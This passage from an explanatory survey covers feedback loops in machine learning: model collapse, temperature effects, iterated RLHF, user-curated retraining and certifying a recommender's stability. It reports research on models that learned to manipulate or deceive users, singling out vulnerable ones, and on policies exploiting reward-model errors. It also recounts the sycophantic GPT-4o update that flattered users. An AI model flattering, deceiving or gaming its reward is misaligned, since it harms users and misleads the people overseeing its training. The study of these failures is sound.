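| Keep all data, equal additions, 10% real | about t^(−0.1) | about 10 billion |
| Keep all data, equal additions, 50% real | about t^(−0.5) | about 100 |
| Keep all data, pool doubles each round, 10% of additions real | 0.95ᵗ | 45 |

Additions of a fixed size have less effect as the pool grows. When the pool doubles each round, new real text always makes up 5% of it, and convergence is geometric again. As long as the pool kept growing as fast as it did from Llama 2 to Llama 3, training would therefore avoid the 10-billion-round problem.

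Hardt's slow rate is compatible with the good results from accumulation. New data changes a large pool slowly, for better or worse, so the pool protects a model that started with good data but also preserves the faults of one that didn't.

### When the model exaggerates

So far the learner has copied its training data accurately, apart from sampling noise, but some models exaggerate patterns in the data. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of healthcare workers that give no clue to each person's job, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model is most accurate on these photographs if it always answers "nurse". If users then post as many photographs labelled by this model as the dataset already holds, and these are added to the dataset, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%. A model that answered "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would be less accurate but would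 leave the share unchanged on average.

This is the main example in *Data Feedback Loops*, in which Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto bound how far such a bias can grow. In each round, the dataset gains m human-labelled and k machine-labelled examples, and the developer keeps all earlier data. Suppose training never produces a model whose bias differs from that of its training data by more than δ. The bias of every later model then stays within

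δ(m + k)/m

of the original human bias. This is another small-gain bound. The machine-labelled share k/(m + k) acts as the loop gain, δ is the disturbance, and 1/(1 − ρ) equals (m + k)/m. If 80% of new labels come from the model, the bias can grow to at most 5δ. If half do, the limit is 2δ.

The first of three tests of the bound used images from ten classes, with dogs in half the pictures. After 90 rounds with 80% machine labels, the share of pictures the model labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown tenfold.

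The second task was to label the people and objects in photographs of activities. For activities where 70% of the people in the dataset were women, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points, the bound allows a shift of 100 points, which excludes no outcome. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time when 80% of the labels were machine-generated, and 95% of the time when half were. For activities with more men than women, the bias grew toward "male".

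The third task was to complete sentences, and the results depended on how the models chose words. Nucleus sampling picks each word at random from the likeliest candidates, while beam search looks for the most probable overall sequence. The original text averaged 0.1 quotation marks per completion. Over the experiment, the models' average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search result exceeded the bound because δ was estimated from the first model alone and later models departed further from their training data. A valid certificate would need to bound δ for every dataset the loop could produce.

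Overfitting the beam-search model to its training set reduced the final count from 5.7 to 0.8, because a model that memorizes its data tends to reproduce the data's frequencies. But the completions became less coherent, and the share of them that the model had memorized rose from 11% to 25%.

### Sampling temperature

Most language models have a setting, called temperature, that makes their output more or less predictable. Sampling at temperature T raises each output's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Lowering T shifts probability toward common outputs, and raising it shifts probability toward rare ones.

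*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves that without enough outside data, sampling at any temperature other than 1 eventually destroys the information in the original dataset. This holds even if the developer keeps all the old data, including the original.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, V, that measures how uneven the output probabilities are. For any set of outputs, V is the largest probability minus the smallest, after the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, V is 0.30. Sampling at T = 0.5 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%, so V rises to 0.55. Sampling at T = 2 changes them to about 42%, 32% and 26%, so V falls to 0.15.

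1. Each new sample moves the pool's distribution a small step towards the temperature-adjusted distribution. The steps shrink as the pool grows, so the random errors average out, and in the long run the distribution follows a smooth path.
2. Along this path, V changes in the direction in which the temperature pushes it, apart from a small error because the model does not fit the pool perfectly.
3. If T is above 1, V falls until the outputs in the set are nearly equally likely, unless one of them gets stuck near zero.
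4. If T is below 1, V rises until at least one output in the set has almost no probability.

This applies to every set of outputs, so at a high temperature the model ends up producing some outputs almost never and the rest about equally often. At a low temperature, nearly all outputs disappear, and a perfect learner almost always ends up with just one. At exactly T = 1, nothing systematically pushes the distribution in any direction, and it may drift only a limited distance from its starting point, with less drift if the original dataset was large. Marchi and colleagues compare this case to a marginally stable system, which an arbitrarily small persistent error can destabilize.

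Keeping old data makes the collapse much slower. Suppose two outputs start at 60% and 40%, and the developer samples at a temperature of 0.7. If each synthetic dataset replaces the last, the larger share reaches 92% after five rounds. If the data accumulate, that share reaches about 74% when the pool is ten times its original size and about 90% when it is a hundred times. This helps explain why Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no rise in error over a few rounds of accumulation, even at a temperature of 0.3.

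For two outputs, we can also calculate how much outside data is enough. Suppose they are equally common in reality, and a share r of each addition is real. Near an even split, sampling at temperature T multiplies a small imbalance by 1/T, and the real data reduce this factor to (1 − r)/T. The even split is therefore stable only if r is above 1 − T, which at T = 0.7 means more than 30% real data. With 10%, the real data prevent complete collapse, but the loop still settles at about 93% for one output and 7% for the other, and chance decides which one dominates. At T = 1, any constant real share above zero is enough.

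### Rare cases and early warnings

A model can lose a rare category even when the average error is under control. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) followed training loops for six rounds in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags at the end, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. They had added noise to the synthetic data, which pushed other items into the "bag" category and spread out the real bags, so a count of bags would have missed the loss.

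In a simpler experiment, each training set had 40 new real points and 88 synthetic ones, with noise added to all the synthetic points. The rare group made up 5% of the real distribution. For a perfect learner without noise, the loop gain would be 88/128, or 0.69, which is below 1. Yet in about 26% of runs, the core of the rare group had fallen below half its proper share after six rounds. A training set of 128 points contains only about six from the rare group, so chance alone can remove much of the group.

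Zhang and colleagues predicted this risk without running the full loop. They trained many models for a single generation from different starting datasets, measured what each produced, and combined the results mathematically over six rounds. Their forecast for the experiment above was 25.6%. For nine of the ten types of model they tried, the average error in the predicted risk was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, a diffusion model with a common faster sampling method, because its output drifted over successive rounds in a way the single-generation tests had not captured. The method gives a probability over a fixed period, which may be more useful to a developer than a guarantee about infinitely many rounds. However, it depends on the later rounds behaving like the tested ones.

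A developer could also watch for signs of collapse. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, tracked perplexity and entropy in language models trained on their own stories. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, and entropy measures how varied its predictions are on a fixed set of prompts. In all five runs, the paper's warning sign, usually a fall in entropy to half its original value, came before perplexity rose to five times its lowest level, by a median of two generations.

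That lead depends partly on the high threshold for visible collapse. In a run with the larger GPT-2 model, entropy fell from 3.48 to 2.12 over three generations while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 25.2, so the drop in entropy was an early sign. But it did not fall below half its starting value until the fourth generation, when perplexity had already doubled to 50. By the tenth generation, perplexity was 208. With 10% real text in each round, perplexity never exceeded 34.

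Zhang also found that models from later generations were harder to repair. After brief training on data that were 0.5% real, perplexity was 64 for a second-generation model and 124 for an eighth-generation one. Longer training with 10% real data reduced both to about 40. A controller that lowered the synthetic share when entropy fell prevented collapse in all five runs on stories, but a constant synthetic share of 27%, equal to the controller's average, worked slightly better. Zhang chose that constant share with hindsight, after seeing what the controller did.

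### Does collapse threaten real training?

*When AI Eats Itself* (2024) argues that adding real data offers "only temporary relief", because good real data are scarce and the right balance is hard to maintain. Marchi and colleagues predict that eventually no model will train effectively on the internet unless someone preserves a copy from before generative models. The claim about temporary relief is too strong if the share of real data stays constant and the model samples faithfully, since the theorems show that the error then stays under control indefinitely. The claim is more plausible if synthetic text displaces real text at an increasing rate, or if most published text comes from models sampled at low temperatures.

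Sceptics reply that the most alarming experiments removed all the real data, which no developer has reason to do. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues for the view that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. The web also still contains plenty of human writing. Visokay and colleagues put the share of web pages with any AI text at 24%. If 24% of a training set were faithful samples from the previous model and the rest were new human text, each round would remove about three quarters of any inherited error.

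Some of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for errors that grow without limit, and they list three other meanings in the literature: convergence to a few outputs, convergence to uniformity, and the amplification of artifacts. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) says a loop has MAD if the expected distance from the real distribution increases with each generation. In the regression example with accumulated data, the error rises from c to 1.25c to 1.36c and approaches 1.64c, so the loop has MAD but does not collapse in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' sense.

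Present evidence favours the sceptics on sudden, general collapse, but it supports the concern about losing rare material. A model can lose an uncommon dialect or a minor scientific field while its average error barely changes. The experiments are also far from commercial practice. Their largest language models have about 125 million parameters, and they mostly follow a single line of models, whereas companies also train on one another's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of this.

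Developers also filter their data, which can help or hurt. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that selecting training images by an entropy measure improved a diffusion model's output quality and its ability to produce new images instead of memorized ones. But Zhang and colleagues cite work in which filtering removed rare cases more often than common ones. A filter that keeps only text resembling what is already common acts like a low sampling temperature, even if people wrote every document.

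## Does retraining on human feedback correct errors or reinforce them?

People can also do the filtering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. RLHF usually has four steps.

1. The developer fine-tunes a model on good example answers. The model in training is called the policy.
2. The policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one.
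3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, a person picks an answer whose score is higher by d with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.
4. The policy learns to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

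The reward model was trained only on answers from the old policy, so its scores for the new policy's answers may be wrong. Training then favours overrated answers (often long ones) as well as good ones. Researchers call this overoptimization. To counter it, developers repeat steps 2 to 4 with the latest policy, a process called iterated RLHF.

Repeated retraining on human feedback creates two loops. In one, the policy's answers become the data for the next reward model, which is used to train the next policy. This happens even if people's preferences never change. In the other, users adapt to the model whose answers they rate. New feedback can correct a reward model that is wrong about what people prefer, but it can't correct errors that arise because people prefer the worse answer.

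### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its scores, called the "gold" reward, were the measure of answer quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the 7-billion-parameter model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps against a new small reward model.

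They plotted the gold reward against the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times as probable each answer is under the new policy as under the old one. For 200-token answers, a divergence of 200 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that each token has become about 2.7 times as likely on average.

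In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences when the policy was restarted from the fine-tuned model each round. The size of the improvement depended on three design choices.

- **Feedback.** Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well but still beat a single round.
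- **Reward models.** Averaging the small reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one. With the larger, 160-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close to the result from pooled feedback.
- **Starting point.** Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the two helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

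The gains levelled off after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization after four. In this experiment, feedback corrected most of the reward model's errors, but a policy that had already learned to exploit those errors was hard to repair. Continuing from the last policy has the same weakness as the lender's integral control.

### Which convergence condition fails?

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply the theory of performative prediction to this loop. The reward model takes the place of the deployed model, and the distribution map gives the answers that a policy produces after training on that reward model. The contraction theorem would then require a smooth, strongly convex loss and a low enough sensitivity.

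They conclude that the sensitivity condition generally fails. The reinforcement-learning algorithm in step 4 can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy, so convergence at the theorem's rate is not guaranteed.

A two-answer example shows how this can happen. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives both answers equally often, and the reward model scores one higher by d. If the penalty has coefficient c, the policy that best balances score and penalty gives the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/c)). A lead of 0.0003 barely moves this probability from 50% when c = 1, but raises it to 95% when c = 0.0001, the value in the experiments. The sensitivity is finite for any positive c but grows in proportion to 1/c. Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, which reduces the sensitivity, but the appendix gives no bound for that case.

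Strong convexity is doubtful too. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) measured the curvature of the loss for a small neural reward model at 81 points during training and found it negative in at least one direction at every point.

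The loop mostly improved in the four-round experiments, even without the guarantee. If a reward model reached a stable point, it could still score better answers too low if its policy never generates them.

### The term that standard training leaves out

When a policy learns to write a certain kind of answer, it also changes the data for the next reward model. Standard RLHF ignores this effect, because step 4 treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues derive what a policy would maximize if its training took the effect into account:

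effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the current score for answer y to prompt x. I(x, y) describes how the reward model's parameters would move if this answer had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g is the direction of movement in those parameters that would raise the policy's average score. The "parameter-steering" term, g · I, estimates how much producing this answer would raise the policy's future scores.

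The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model. For a reward model that learns from numerical ratings, a simplified version is

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the answer's true usefulness and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training changes its score. Suppose one answer has a score of 8 but a true usefulness of 5, and another has 7.8 for both. Standard training prefers the first. If ‖∇r‖² is 2 and the correction has a weight of 0.1, the first answer's total falls to 8 − 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 7.4, and the second one wins.

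The exact term doesn't always favour honesty, though. If correcting an overrated answer raised the scores of the policy's other answers, the policy would earn a bonus for producing the overrated answer. The simplified version avoids this because it counts only an answer's effect on its own score.

"Alignment collapse" is the failure of standard training in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them. In the simplest test, an answer is a point in a 50-dimensional space. Usefulness reaches its maximum of 10 when the first three coordinates equal 2 and the rest are zero. The reward model cannot represent a peak because it is linear, so its score keeps rising in one direction. Under standard training, the policy increasingly used the other 47 coordinates to raise its score, and its true usefulness fell. With the correction, it settled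 close to the peak.

They also prove that an idealized version of the standard loop converges to the wrong point. This version uses the constants from this test, ignores the slight decay of the reward model's weights, and starts with the reward model pointing exactly at the peak. The policy still overshoots the peak, which is 3.46 units from the origin, and settles at 4.99, where its usefulness is about 5 out of 10. The reward model also gives this answer a score of about 5. As with the clip that settled at 20 minutes, the loop converges and the error does not show up in the data.

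### A test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In every round, the policy generated eight short answers and was trained on the one with the highest total. They used a frozen copy of the original Llama in place of the human judges and trained only the last layer of the reward model.

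One version of the correction used the judge's preferences when choosing among the eight answers. The other estimated the reward model's error from recent changes in its scores, assuming that a score was probably too high if training had just lowered it. A separate language model then compared the answers that the trained policies gave to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

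| Correction | Wins against standard RLHF | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the judge's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Without them | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% partly reflects extra information, because standard training did not use the judge to choose answers. The 54.6% is a fairer test of a method that a company could use, but the advantage is small, and counting each tie as half a win reduces the figure to 52.5%. Each policy also came from a single training run.

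The judge treated an answer as good if the original Llama assigned it a high probability, which differs from what people want and from what TruthfulQA measures. Some of the gain may also have come from caution. The policy with the larger advantage sometimes declined to answer easy questions, such as one about the United Arab Emirates, and the evaluator was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods. The experiment compared the trained policies only with each other, so it doesn't show that standard RLHF made the original model worse.

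### Why one loop improved and the other collapsed

The two papers seem to disagree about whether repeated feedback helps, but they mostly studied different conditions. Gauthier and colleagues ran additional tests that make the results easier to compare, using a ten-dimensional version of the toy problem with a neural reward model under standard training.

| Condition | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
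|---|---|---|
| All past feedback kept | highest gold reward | policy approached the true optimum |
| Larger reward model | higher gold reward | collapse largely disappeared |
| Policy continues from the last round, with limited past feedback | did not recover from overoptimization | collapsed with a small reward model |

Collapse was more likely when the reward model was too small to represent true usefulness. With two layers of 32 units, the policy stayed far from the optimum, but two layers of 256 units largely prevented this. Storing the 500 most recent feedback examples instead of only the latest one did not reliably help, but keeping the full history did.

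A plausible explanation is that a small reward model has to lose accuracy on some answers to gain it on others. If it trains only on recent answers, it loses the corrections that moved the policy out of an earlier region, and the policy can go back. A larger model trained on the full history can keep its old corrections while adding new ones. Restarting the policy also removes behaviors it learned from earlier errors.

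Neither paper measured a loop gain, so these conditions make correction more likely but don't certify it. Both used a judge with fixed preferences, which leaves out the loop in which a model changes users' preferences and so changes the feedback they give.

### When users choose what to keep

Users can shape a model without a reward model. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the users' choices.

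*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of selection. It assumes that users choose one of K outputs with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's appeal. If K is very large, each round of retraining multiplies each output's probability by e^r and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the result is the same as RLHF with a coefficient of 1/t on the penalty for departing from the original model, so the penalty weakens every round.

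Suppose two styles of picture start out equally common, and users would choose one of them 52.5% of the time in a direct comparison. That style's share reaches 73% after 10 rounds and 99.3% after 50. For any K of 2 or more, Ferbach and colleagues prove that average appeal approaches its maximum and that differences in appeal vanish. This loss of diversity happens even with unlimited data, whereas training on unselected output loses diversity through sampling errors.

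Mixing in real data limits the effect. Selection can multiply an output's share by at most K in one round. If the developer adds λ selected outputs for each real one, the excess over the real data therefore passes from one round to the next with a gain of at most

λK/(1 + λ).

The gain is below 1 when λ is below 1/(K − 1), and in that case no output becomes more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as common as in the real data. With four pictures to choose from (K = 4) and one selected picture for every five real ones (λ = 0.2), the gain is 0.67 and the limit is 2.5 times. Within this limit, average appeal to users still rises above its level in the real data.

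A selection criterion that looks neutral can also introduce bias. In one experiment on photographs of ten kinds of object, Ferbach and colleagues favoured images that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label. The proportions became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. When the retraining data included two real images for every selected one, the proportions stayed roughly equal. Real data is weaker protection against malicious selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not prevent such selection from misaligning a model.

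### Selection by a reliable check

Selection can also improve a model if the people or programs selecting its answers recognize good work. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who share an answer only when it solves their problem. The researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter model 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked the answers, and they trained each new generation of the model on the correct ones from all earlier generations, keeping only the shortest when a task had several.

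After five generations, the model solved 196% more tasks on two kinds of puzzle and 401% more on the third. In the block puzzles, the number solved rose from 52 to 154 with selection, but only to 79 when the model trained on all its answers. The final training set contained 356 solutions with selection and 4,017 answers without it. Later generations also found longer plans than the original model did, so they had learned more than how to format an answer. However, the tests used the same tasks as the training, and progress slowed after the third generation. The researchers saw no sign of collapse in runs of up to ten generations.

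Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on accepted answers is a special case of reinforcement learning in which an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. For puzzles, the program that checks the answers defines the reward exactly. When people decide what to share online, nobody has written the reward down, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that it could conflict with a model's safety training.

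### Users who adapt to the model

Exposure to a model can change what its users consider a good answer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the theory of user selection by letting users' preferences move a little towards the average of the model's output after each round. Without outside data, the loop can then settle on any single kind of output, with users who prefer exactly that kind. If one kind starts with a large enough lead, the loop settles on it.

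With enough outside data, there is one resting point, and the loop reaches it from any start. The sufficient condition is

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where η is the share of user-selected data. L_p limits how strongly a change in the model affects the selected data, and L_w does the same for a change in preferences. The factor of 2 reflects how far preferences eventually move when the model changes. The speed at which users adapt doesn't appear in the condition, so slow adaptation delays the loop without changing the threshold.

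The certificate is extremely strict. Even if users chose almost at random, it would require η to be below one sixth. For the selective users in the paper's image experiments, the formulas allow roughly one selected image in 10 billion. Yet with 10% selected images, the proportions of ten kinds of object stayed nearly equal for 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. With only selected images, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when users initially preferred them, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats.

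These experiments are better evidence about selection than about changing preferences. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so at least 80% of the original preference remained after 20 rounds. The model would have drifted towards aeroplanes even if users' preferences had been fixed.

### Ratings as a reward

A user who clicks thumbs up reports how an answer felt at the time. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated ratings of this kind. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

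An average would hide such behaviour. If a model manipulates every vulnerable user and nobody else, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of containing no manipulation. The users in this study were simulated, but companies such as Cursor now train on real users' reactions.

The best-documented failure at a large company is the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, which OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

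The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer has the higher weighted total once user ratings make up more than about 44% of the weight. A policy that maximizes the total could therefore change abruptly after a small change in the weights.

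OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The small trial in which users seemed to like the model relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that had helped train it, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' response.

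The episode is good evidence that training on user ratings can make a model more flattering, and that the same ratings can then hide the problem. It is not evidence of a runaway loop, which would require OpenAI to have trained another model on ratings of the sycophantic one and made it more sycophantic still. The public record covers only one trip around the loop, with several changes made at once, so it is consistent with a loop gain of either 0.5 or 1.5.

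OpenAI said afterwards that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but if they come to expect it, training for long-term satisfaction will reinforce flattery too.

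## Could the loop around a real product be certified?

The public record of OpenAI's sycophantic update has too little detail to calculate a loop gain, so a company that wanted a certificate would have to measure its own loop. For example, a video platform that retrains its recommender every week might want to guarantee that the average viewing time for each category of clip stays within 2 minutes of its present value.

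### A worked certificate

The platform first chooses its signals. The model signal is the predicted viewing time for each category, in minutes above or below today's prediction, and the data signal gives the actual averages in the same way. The platform measures both in the sup norm, the largest deviation in any category and any week, because its promise covers every category in every week. It must also state the disturbances it expects. Suppose sampling noise and the seasons move an average by at most 0.2 minutes a week.

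Next come the gains. Suppose an experiment puts viewers' sensitivity at 0.6 ± 0.2 minutes of viewing per minute of prediction, and an analysis of the training method limits its gain to 1.2. (If habits build up slowly, the sensitivity has to include the effects that appear in later weeks.)

| Sensitivity | Loop gain | Disturbances magnified up to | Largest drift (minutes) | Weeks to halve a deviation |
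|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 1.9 times | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 3.6 times | 0.7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 25 times | 5 | 17 |

At the central estimate, the platform easily keeps its promise to limit drift to 2 minutes. But a certificate has to use the upper bound, where the loop is still stable but drift can exceed 2 minutes. Keeping drift within that limit means a magnification of at most 10, which requires a loop gain of at most 0.9 and so a sensitivity of at most 0.75. The platform could try to narrow the sensitivity estimate to ± 0.15, which takes about 1.8 times as much data. It could also lower the loop gain with a stronger penalty. If the penalty reduces the training gain from 1.2 to 1, the loop gain at the upper bound falls to 0.8 and the largest drift to 1 minute.

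Certification also depends on what "± 0.2" means. Suppose it is a 95% confidence interval with normally distributed errors. With a training gain of 1.2, the loop gain reaches 1 at a sensitivity of 0.83, and there is roughly a 1% chance that the true sensitivity is higher. A platform that wanted 99.9% confidence would have to assume a sensitivity of about 0.92, which gives a loop gain of 1.1, so the loop could not be certified. With four times as much data, the platform could assume a sensitivity of 0.76 at the same confidence, which gives a magnification of 11.

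The experiment must also cover every model the loop could produce. At a loop gain of 0.96, viewing could drift by 5 minutes and predictions by 1.2 × 5 = 6, so the platform would have to test predictions up to 6 minutes from today's. With the stronger penalty, neither can drift by more than 1 minute, so testing predictions up to 1 minute from today's is enough. Lowering the gain therefore makes the certificate easier to check as well as stronger.

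Finally, the platform needs a monitor that voids the certificate when an assumption fails. If predictions change by 0.5 minutes between two weeks, viewing should change by at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8 minutes, where 0.4 is the most that disturbances can differ between the weeks. A larger change means one of the bounds is wrong. The platform would go back to the baseline model and stop retraining, which opens the loop, until it had measured the sensitivity again.

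This monitor can miss a serious error when predictions barely move. If the true sensitivity were 1.2, a 0.5-minute change in predictions would move viewing by 0.6 minutes, which is within the limit. A deliberate change of 3 minutes would expose the problem, because viewing would move by at least 3.2 minutes when the limit is 2.8. Events such as a new screen layout, a launch in another country or a change of training method should void the certificate before any data arrive.

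### Estimating the gain from past models

The cheapest estimate uses models that the company has already trained. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough if the stable signal and the feedback coefficient stay constant. For one clip, b is the second change in the prediction divided by the first. Predictions of 0, 2 and 3.8 minutes changed by 2 and then by 1.8, so b is 0.9. The platform can then work out that the stable signal is 2 minutes and that the loop will settle at 20, without waiting for it to do so. (If it trains with a penalty of δ, it multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ.)

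For many clips at once, write x(0), x(1) and x(2) for the three lists of predictions. Then

b = ⟨x(2) − x(1), x(1) − x(0)⟩ / ‖x(1) − x(0)‖².

This is an average of the clips' separate ratios, with more weight on clips whose predictions moved further. If half the clips had a coefficient of 0.3, half had 1.2 and all moved equally at first, the formula would give 0.75, which suggests stability, even though predictions for half the catalogue would diverge. Hardt also gives a version that estimates each clip's coefficient separately, which would detect the problem.

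Both versions fail if the environment drifts. The predictions 0, 2 and 3.8 also result from b = 1.1 if the stable signal falls from 2 minutes to 1.6 between the rounds, because 1.6 + 1.1 × 2 = 3.8. A loop that settles and a loop that grows can therefore produce the same first three models. When only the stable signal drifts, the estimate is wrong by the change in the signal divided by the previous change in the prediction. The error is therefore largest near a resting point, where predictions hardly change but tastes still do. If the signal falls by 0.1 minutes just after a prediction has risen by 0.2, the estimate is too low by 0.5.

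Data from a running loop can also mislead because the model and the people react to the same events. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes this bias for neural networks that control machines such as powered exoskeletons. Engineers often can't switch off the existing controller while they collect data, because the machine would fall over. The controller's actions are then correlated with unmeasured disturbances, and the network partly learns the disturbances instead of the machine.

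Suppose a news event raises interest in a topic on the video platform by v minutes, and the recommender detects the event and raises its prediction by half of v. Suppose the predictions also vary for unrelated reasons, with the same variance as v. If the true sensitivity is 0.6, a simple regression of viewing on predictions gives 1.0, because it attributes part of the event's effect to the recommender. If the recommender instead lowers its prediction by half of v, the regression gives 0.2. The underestimate is the dangerous error, because a true sensitivity of 1.1 would be estimated as 0.7.

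Sampling errors are a further problem because each new model contains its own error plus what remains of earlier models' errors. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive confidence regions that account for both. In a one-number loop with gain ρ, the variance of the error builds up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of a single round. A 95% interval that ignores the inherited error then contains the noise-free value about 83% of the time at ρ = 0.72, and only about 42% of the time at ρ = 0.96.

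Gao and colleagues estimate how strongly the data respond to the model by deploying slightly altered versions of it and measuring how the probabilities of different records change. Their method needs many records per round but few rounds, which suits a company that rarely releases models. They tested it on synthetic data, a simulated school programme and a system that chooses which language-model responses to sample and then learns from them. Conventional confidence regions often missed the stable point in these tests. The method's regions are an improvement, but they assume that the population's response stays the same from round to round. They also describe the response only near the models the company deployed, whereas a certificate needs a limit for every model the company might deploy.

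### Random experiments

Randomly assigning people to different models at the same time removes much of this problem, since news and seasons affect every group alike. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this for web search without help from the search companies. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results, and over five months it recorded about 57,000 ordinary searches. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than 50%. When the researchers also added advertisements or shopping boxes above the results, clicks fell by 66%. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, but few participants used it.

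The study was designed to measure performative power, the most that a platform can change people's average behaviour by choosing among a set of actions. Each tested action gives a lower bound on this, because an untested one might have a larger effect. *Performative Power*, the 2022 paper that defined the measure, derives such a bound from earlier research on search advertising. It calculates that the first advertising slot earns 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second, an increase of 21%. Lower bounds are useful to a competition authority that wants to prove a platform is powerful, but a stability certificate needs an upper bound. No finite set of experiments can supply one without an assumption about the untested cases.

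The platform also has to convert a ranking effect into a gain. Suppose 40% of searches lead to a click on the top result, and losing first place cuts this to 23%. If changing the model's scores by 0.01 swaps the top two results in 1% of searches, the average click rate changes by 0.17 percentage points, a gain of 0.17. If it swaps them in 20% of searches, the gain is 3.4. The 42% effect is consistent with both gains, so the platform also needs to know how close its scores usually are. It can get that from its own logs, but outside researchers generally can't.

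### Fitted models and simulators

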